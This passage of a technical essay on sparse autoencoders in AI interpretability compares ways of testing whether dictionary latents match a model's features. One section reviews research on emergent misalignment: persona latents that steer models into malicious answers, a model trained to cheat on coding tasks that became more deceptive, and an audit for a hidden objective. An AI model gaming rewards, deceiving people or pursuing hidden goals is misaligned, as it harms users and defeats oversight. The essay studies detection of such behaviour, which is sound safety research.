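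Fewer than 20% of the latents match a Swiss-Prot concept. To describe the others, Simon and Zou gave a language model examples of proteins that activated a latent, along with information about them from the database. For 1,200 latents, they then had the language model use its description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the latent. The median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72. How well a latent matched a Swiss-Prot concept was almost unrelated to how well the language model could describe it.

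A latent without a label in one database isn't necessarily a new concept. One unlabelled latent responds to the hexapeptide beta helix, a structure biologists have already named. Another responded to a protein that had no label for a pattern called a Nudix box. This looked like a mistake until a second database confirmed that the protein has one. A third latent suggests binding sites that Swiss-Prot doesn't list, though Simon and Zou say these still need testing. These latents point to gaps in the database, and perhaps in biological knowledge, but the confirmed cases involve known concepts.

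The test with shuffled weights counts only latents that match a Swiss-Prot concept, so it doesn't settle whether the others represent new biology. To show that an unlabelled latent represents new biology, researchers would need a separate prediction they could test in the laboratory.

### Personas and hidden objectives

OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment is closer to the problem safety researchers care about. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance.

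They used an SAE with 2.1 million latents to compare the model's activations before and after this training. They ranked the latents by how much their average activity increased on 44 test prompts, kept the top 1,000, and steered the model with each one to find the ten that most strongly controlled the bad behaviour. The most influential latent responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to prompts that try to bypass safety training by giving the model a role to play. Adding the direction of this "toxic persona" latent made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the retrained models.

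*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar latents in four open models. Steering with single latents made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models to nearly normal behaviour. These interventions give the optimistic argument some of the support it lacks, because they show that the models' behaviour depends on the directions the dictionaries found.

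The GPT-4o dictionary contained some overlapping latents. Six of the ten latents were related to sarcasm, directly or loosely, and the main persona latents had directions that were more similar to each other than random directions are, but not identical. GPT-4o may distinguish several kinds of sarcasm, or the SAE may have split a broader feature. This uncertainty mattered little here because several of the latents suggested the same explanation.

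Villains and sarcasm are also familiar concepts, but it was surprising that training on bad car advice would strengthen them in a model. Researchers might have reached this idea without a dictionary, because a "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some of OpenAI's reasoning models after similar training. Wang and colleagues still report that SAEs helped them progress faster than simpler ways of analysing activations did.

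They acknowledge that they already knew about the misbehaviour and had prompts that reliably produced it. To see how much this knowledge mattered, they repeated the ranking using only the training data for the narrow task. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100, a list short enough for a person to inspect. They did not find a way to do the steering tests without knowing what behaviour to measure.

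The toxic persona latent also became more active before the usual tests detected a problem. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model scored 0% for misalignment. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. The latent was more active, too, in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which had become more deceptive but scored 0% on the main misalignment test. The team had chosen the latent for its link to a different kind of misbehaviour, so this last result is the closest these studies come to detecting an unforeseen problem.

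An auditing game, in which investigators looked for a hidden objective in a language model, gave a less encouraging result. SAE methods initially seemed to be the best tools, but Marks reports that semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, was a good alternative. He concludes that people can learn more from training data without interpretability than he had realised. In his view, this lowers the value of interpretability in general more than it counts against SAEs. Success in such an audit is therefore weak evidence that dictionaries have a special advantage.

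### False leads and missed mechanisms

Peng and colleagues have a good answer to worries about unreliable latents. Once a latent suggests a concept, researchers can test the concept without the latent. For example, they can label headlines for surprise and check whether those labels predict clicks. The test uses only the labels, so it works even if the latent missed half of the surprising headlines. If the suggestion was wrong, the test will usually show that.

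The headline study supports this, since its test on new texts ruled out 15 of its 60 hypotheses. The analysis of congressional speeches took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, so a few false leads are easy to tolerate.

The check works less well for the discoveries expected under the mismatch view, because researchers can't label texts for a concept that nobody can describe. A faulty description can also make them reject a good latent, and AxBench showed that automatic descriptions are often wrong. Interventions can mislead too. In the network that draws animals from fifty numbers, adding the direction of a "giraffe" latent could well produce a giraffe, although the network has no variable for giraffes.

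A larger limitation is that researchers only test hypotheses drawn from the dictionary, so they never test a mechanism that has no latent. Movva and colleagues measured this kind of loss by creating an outcome from five known categories of Wikipedia article and checking whether their method could recover them. It recovered two exactly. The other three hypotheses were related but too broad or too narrow, such as roads in New York State instead of roads across the Northeast. The average F1 was 0.58 with five categories and 0.47 with fifteen, though other methods did worse.

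The work on Claude has similar gaps. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small part of what the model does. In one example, Claude had to give the opposite of "small" in several languages. A crucial step seemed to work by changing which tokens the attention heads attended to, which their method could not show. Even a dictionary with perfect latents would miss this step if researchers used it in the same way.

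Some of what a dictionary misses shows up in its reconstruction error. Lindsey and colleagues include this error in the diagrams they use to follow a computation, so a reader can see when an unexplained part matters. But absorption and splitting need not increase the error, so a dictionary can miss something even when its error is small.

How much a missed mechanism matters depends on what someone wants to claim. Learning half of what makes headlines popular is useful to a publisher. But a developer who says that a model has no hidden objective because no SAE latent indicates one needs the dictionary to be nearly complete. According to Marks, many people became interested in SAEs because of enumerative safety, a plan that relies on exhaustive and highly accurate interpretability. The pessimistic argument is a serious objection to that plan, since a feature the dictionary misses could be the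 dangerous one.

The mismatch view doesn't make the plan work. Even if every latent corresponded to a feature, people would still have to recognise which unfamiliar features were dangerous, and a complete list would offer little protection if they didn't understand the important ones.

### How much discovery is worth

In his exchange with Marks, Neel Nanda wrote that "finding unknown unknowns remains promising but is a weaker claim alone". Discovery doesn't require crisp concepts or a complete breakdown of activations, so SAEs can succeed at it without fulfilling the hopes that first made them attractive. Nanda still leaned towards making discovery a central focus of the field, though he saw good arguments on both sides. Another participant questioned whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that don't require access to a model's activations or expensive training beforehand.

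Marks guesses that only about 35% of interpretability's value lies in finding unanticipated problems. He thinks most of the value lies in overseeing how a model reaches its answers when no data can isolate the part that worries people. For example, a model might tell people what it has found to be correct, or what they already believe. If both give the same answers on all the available examples, a probe can't learn the difference, but someone who inspects the latents might be able to.

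Marks and his colleagues tried a simple version of this with a classifier that relied on gender when it should not have. They used people's understanding of the latents to remove the influence of gender, without any data that separated gender from the classifier's real task. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than they had thought. Marks still believes the approach could solve problems that almost no other method can. Someone else in the discussion doubted that such problems would arise in practice if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

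Recall failures are more damaging in this kind of work than in a search for hypotheses, because the investigator already knows the concept and must find the latents that carry it, preferably all of them. On the distortion view, the SAE may have split the concept across narrow latents that are easy to miss. On the mismatch view, the model never had a single feature for the concept, so the investigator must piece it together from unfamiliar parts, without labels to check the result. A dictionary that perfectly matched the model's features would help with the 35%, but this other work could still be very difficult.

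## Tests that separate the two views for a given concept

Both views explain why a probe can detect harmful intent when no single latent does, so choosing between them requires a test for which they predict different results. The most useful tests examine what the model does with the information, since the probe has already shown that the information is there.

### Changing the activation along the probe's direction

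If Gemma has a variable for harmful intent, changing that variable should change the behaviour that depends on it, such as refusal. Researchers can test this by patching. They run the model on a harmful prompt A and a harmless prompt B, giving activations $h_A$ and $h_B$. They then move B's activation along the probe's direction $v$, a vector of length 1, until its value in that direction equals A's:

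$$h_B' = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

On the distortion view, this sets B's variable for harmful intent to its value in A, so Gemma should refuse B, whatever kind of harmful request A was.

Suppose the mismatch view is right, and Gemma has only thirty narrow features related to harm, all at right angles to each other, which the probe weights equally. Prompt A activates the weapons feature at a value of 1, and prompt B activates none of the thirty. Patching then gives each of the thirty features a value of 1/30 in B. If features that are barely active don't affect later layers, Gemma will answer B as before.

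But later layers might add up the thirty features. Thirty features at 1/30 strength each have the same total as one at full strength, so Gemma would refuse B, as the distortion view predicts. In that case, the model combines the features after the layer under study, and a dictionary for a later layer might have the missing latent. The edit might also change a variable for refusal instead of one for harmful intent. To check this, researchers could ask Gemma whether the request is harmful and see whether the edit changes that answer too.

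Less obviously, an edit can work through a route the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a tiny network as an example. The network takes a number $x$, stores it as $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second entry plus the third. The first entry doesn't affect the output, and the second is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third and equals $x$.

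Patching from an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1, along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the stored vector from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so the edit succeeds fully even though the third entry is unchanged. It works because the patch uses the difference between the inputs in the first entry, which has no effect on the output, to change the second entry, which normally never varies.

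Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model uses information about which name came first to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". The team trained a direction to carry this information in an MLP that contributes little to the task. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the MLP's whole activation slightly strengthened the preference. They found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so such an effect doesn't require anything the MLP has learned.

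A direction in the residual stream did much better on the same checks. The reduction was 140.7% for the direction, 127.5% for the direction without the part that the relevant attention heads can't read, and 123.6% for the whole activation. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average. The residual stream is a safer place for such tests because all information from earlier layers at that token has to pass through it.

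Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the check can reject a genuine route. When they apply it to the third entry of the tiny network, only 20% of the effect remains. That figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. If the direction is scaled back to length 1, as in ordinary patching, the third entry keeps its full effect, but so does the misleading direction, so the check can't separate them in this network. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases.

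A failed edit can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a model may have several routes for the same information, so blocking one it uses may change nothing. The probe's direction may also differ from the model's own, for instance because the probe learned to subtract an unrelated variable.

### Editing latents and keeping the error

A method from the first-letter study would make this test more precise. Researchers would remove the probe's direction from a latent for requests about weapons and check whether the latent still affects refusals. Most of its effect should disappear if the latent has absorbed part of a general feature for harmful intent, but should remain if Gemma responds to weapons separately.

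As in that study, researchers should keep the reconstruction error, so that losing it doesn't change the model's behaviour by itself. They can do this with an error-preserving edit:

$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, the columns of $D$ are the latents' directions, and $z$ and $z'$ are the latents' values before and after the edit. The edit adds only the intended difference to $h$, so if $z' = z$, the activation doesn't change.

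This isolates the effect of the edit, but Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that the new activation may be one the model would never produce. They suggest comparing the result with that of random edits of the same size and using latent values from real prompts.

### Building the dictionary from labels

Researchers can also build a small dictionary directly from human labels and test how well it describes and controls the model, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) did for the same name-completion task in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. If this dictionary works well where an SAE does not, the labels must match at least part of the model's computation.

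Each prompt has three labels: the name to predict, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. Each label value gets a vector, which is the average activation of all prompts with that value minus the overall average. Adding a prompt's three vectors to the overall average gives a reconstruction of its activation. An edit changes one label by subtracting the vector for the old value and adding the vector for the new one. When an edit could change the model's answer, it agreed with the ideal replacement activation more than 80% of the time.

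Editing the latents of SAEs trained on the task's own prompts could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name to predict, but it took more latents. With SAEs trained on general web text, a clear effect often required changing 32 or more latents. An algorithm picked whichever latents brought the activation closest to the target, so no latent had to match a label, and an SAE that divided the task differently but usefully could still have done well.

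The team also identified two ways in which SAEs mishandled the labels. One is feature occlusion, in which a slightly stronger feature hides a weaker one. At one attention head, the name to predict and the repeated name both affected the model's answer, but across a wide range of training settings, the SAEs found latents for many of the names to predict and few of the repeated names. The vectors for the names to predict were slightly longer, and when the team shrank them in the activations, the SAEs found more latents for repeated names.

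This is strong evidence of distortion, because the model used both names throughout. A similar experiment might work for harmful intent. If the vectors for a request's topic are longer than the vector for its intent, researchers could shrink the topic vectors, retrain the SAE, and check whether a latent for intent appears.

In feature over-splitting, an SAE spreads a simple binary label over many latents. Representing the order of the names often took ten or more latents, each active on a small group of prompts with no obvious shared meaning. The team reproduced this with artificial data that formed two clusters. An SAE with enough randomly placed latents had a lower loss than an ideal SAE with one latent per cluster, at any strength of the L1 penalty and even with unlimited data. They add that over-splitting doesn't necessarily mean the SAE has failed, since the label may not be part of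 the best sparse description of the model's states.

A supervised dictionary can unfairly favour the distortion view because its vectors come from human labels. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that very different labels might describe the computation equally well. Averaging over all harmful prompts would also blend any narrow features into one vector, whether or not the model combines them.

One remedy is to build a separate vector for each kind of request by comparing harmful and harmless prompts on the same topic. If Gemma has only unrelated narrow features, the vectors for weapons and fraud should be almost at right angles. If it also has a general feature as strong as each narrow one, the cosine similarity between the vectors should be about 0.5. A moderate similarity could still come from something else the harmful prompts share, such as asking for instructions.

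### Retraining and the theory of atomic features

Retraining the dictionary is the most direct test of the distortion view. If Gemma has the feature, an SAE with suitable data, enough latents and a good design should learn a clean latent for it, whereas if Gemma lacks it, better training should improve the narrow latents without producing a general one. Further training on chats closed about half of the gap for harmful intent, which is too little to decide between the two views.

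Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, predict what should happen as a dictionary grows. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from one very large set. They then prove that a dictionary too small to hold them all should still recover the most common ones, provided that it allows the right number of active latents and its loss is close enough to the lowest possible. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, with the atoms ordered from most to least common. A dictionary with $m$ latents recovers atom $i$ if

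$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the dictionary's size. In other words, the atom must be common enough compared with all the atoms for which the dictionary has no room.

The theory makes three predictions. Many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different data should share latents. Large enough dictionaries should contain both general features and their more specific cases, even if the general ones disappear at intermediate sizes.

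The team tested these predictions by training SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of 4,096 had a match in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different data shared 26–59% of their latents. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which data vary most, the figure never exceeded 15%.

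The general latent for the letter *a* illustrates the third prediction. For each two-letter beginning, the table shows the share of inputs on which the latent was active.

| Latents in the dictionary | *ah* | *ab* | *ap* | *as* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The limit on active latents seems to have caused the drop, which disappeared when the team allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest. A researcher who looked only at the 2,048-latent dictionary might conclude that the model had no general feature for *a*.

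This is more hopeful than the earlier finding that absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, partly because the assumptions differ. In the earlier example of "short", the letter and word features both had a value of 1, so one latent could replace two without any error. In the new theory, the features can vary in strength, and the specific one can be stronger than the general one. A single latent with a fixed direction can't reproduce every such combination.

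The theory suggests testing a missing concept by training a series of dictionaries with increasing numbers of both total and active latents. A latent for the concept that appears, or returns, and then persists at larger sizes would support the distortion view. The mismatch view would gain support if no such latent ever appeared, even though the dictionaries reliably recovered other features about as common.

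Peng and colleagues tested the theory's general predictions but not this use of it, and have not yet tested it on the residual stream of a language model. The theorem's guarantee is also weak for rare features. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common atom falls as $i^{-1.5}$, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only as the cube root of the dictionary's size, so doubling that number takes eight times as many latents. Their simulations recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

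Adding thousands of harmful requests to the SAE's training data may produce a clean latent for a category that Gemma doesn't use, as with the giraffes in the animal-drawing network. The new latent should therefore also pass the patching test.

### Looking in the reconstruction error

In some versions of the distortion view, part of the feature is in the reconstruction error. Researchers can check this by training a probe on the error alone. If the probe detects harmful intent, the SAE has left out relevant information. If the mismatch view is right and the SAE has recovered all the narrow features, the error should contain little information about harmful intent.

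This test is easy to misread because an L1 penalty makes latent values too small. If an SAE rebuilt every feature at 90% of its true strength, the remaining 10% would be in the error, where a linear probe could read it perfectly by using larger weights to make up for the weak signal. Researchers therefore need to measure how much of the probe's original signal is in the error, as well as whether a new probe can detect it.

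A negative result also has limits, because absorption and splitting don't necessarily add to the error. Conversely, the SAE may have missed some narrow features related to harm. The error would then contain information about harmful intent even if Gemma has no general feature for it.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits the error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a remainder that it can't. New SAEs trained on the remainder had worse reconstructions and less interpretable latents than those trained on the linear part. The size of the remainder was also harder to predict from the activation, which suggests that it contains fewer features the original dictionary had not learned. This split could refine the test for harmful intent. If the concept were readable mainly from the linear part, a missing feature would be a plausible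 explanation, but a signal found mainly in the remainder would be harder to interpret.

The error also affects the model's behaviour. In GPT-2 Small, replacing a residual-stream activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as replacing it with a random vector at the same distance from the original. For attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. SAE errors in the residual stream therefore seem to fall in directions that affect later layers. The comparison may exaggerate this, because much of a random change probably falls in directions that have little effect on those layers.

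A large effect still doesn't show which concept the error contains. To find out, researchers could remove only the probe's direction from the error and see whether Gemma refuses fewer harmful requests. If it does, the SAE has left out something that affects refusals.

### Trying a rival concept

The mismatch view also predicts that some other description will fit the model better than the human concept does, which the other tests mostly don't check. For Othello-GPT, "mine or theirs" was such a description. For harmful intent, an alternative might be "asks for dangerous instructions without a fictional setting", or a combination of a few latents.

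The test is to compare how well the human label and the rival predict what Gemma will do, especially on prompts where they disagree. Suppose that, on 1,000 prompts, the two agree on 940 and differ on 60. Gemma's refusals match the human label on 900 prompts and the rival on 930. The whole difference comes from the 60 disputed prompts, where the rival is right 45 times and the label 15 times. If the distortion view is correct, the human label should usually be right on those prompts.

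A rival concept could predict Gemma's refusals better than harmful intent does, even if Gemma represents harmful intent accurately. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, and their policy may differ from the benchmark's definition of harm, so Gemma's refusals could follow the policy instead. Researchers should therefore also test the rival on other behaviour, such as the warnings Gemma includes when it complies.

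Researchers who try hundreds of rivals will also find one that fits by chance, so they need to choose the rival on one set of prompts and test it on another. If the rival is a combination of latents, they should compare it with an equally complex combination of ordinary neurons or random directions, since any flexible predictor may fit refusals better than a fixed label.

### A worked example

We can use Bayes' rule to weigh each result. We divide the chance of the result on the distortion view by its chance on the mismatch view, then multiply the prior odds of distortion to mismatch by that ratio. The numbers below are invented. We start from equal odds and assume that the results are independent once we know which view is true.

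| Invented result | Chance on the distortion view | Chance on the mismatch view | Ratio | Odds for the distortion view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another probe has an AUROC of 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.06 to 1 |
| Patching makes Gemma refuse harmless prompts | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4 | 4.2 to 1 |
| Retraining produces no clean latent | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 2.1 to 1 |
| A probe detects the concept in the error | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 3.0 to 1 |
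| The human label beats the best rival | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 | 8.9 to 1 |

The final odds correspond to a probability of about 90% for the distortion view. If the patching and rival tests had gone the other way, their ratios would have been 0.40/0.85 and 0.25/0.75, and the same calculation would have given about 10%. These two tests have a large effect because the views differ on what the model uses. Another good probe score would barely change the odds, because a probe is likely to succeed under either view. Even ten more scores like the one in the table, if independent, would multiply the odds by only 1.7.

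The chances for patching are far from 0 and 1 because a success could come from an unused route or from later layers adding up narrow features, and a failure could come from a second route for the same information. If researchers rule out some of these possibilities, the ratio grows. The table omits the supervised dictionary because its edits partly repeat the patching test, so multiplying by both ratios would count some of the evidence twice.

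### When both views are partly right

The calculation assumes that only one view is right, but for some concepts both will be partly right. Gemma might have no feature for harmful intent and still have a related one that the SAE distorts. A rival concept that matches the related feature would then predict refusals better than the human label, but it would have no clean latent either. Similarly, in Othello-GPT, "mine" fits the model much better than "black", but single latents still capture "mine" poorly. So when a rival concept predicts better than the human label, researchers should repeat the patching and retraining tests on the rival.

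The model could also combine a weak general feature with several strong narrow ones. Patching along the probe's direction might then restore 40% of the normal refusals, with the rest depending on features for weapons, fraud and so on. Treating such a result as support for only one view would hide how much of the behaviour depends on each feature.
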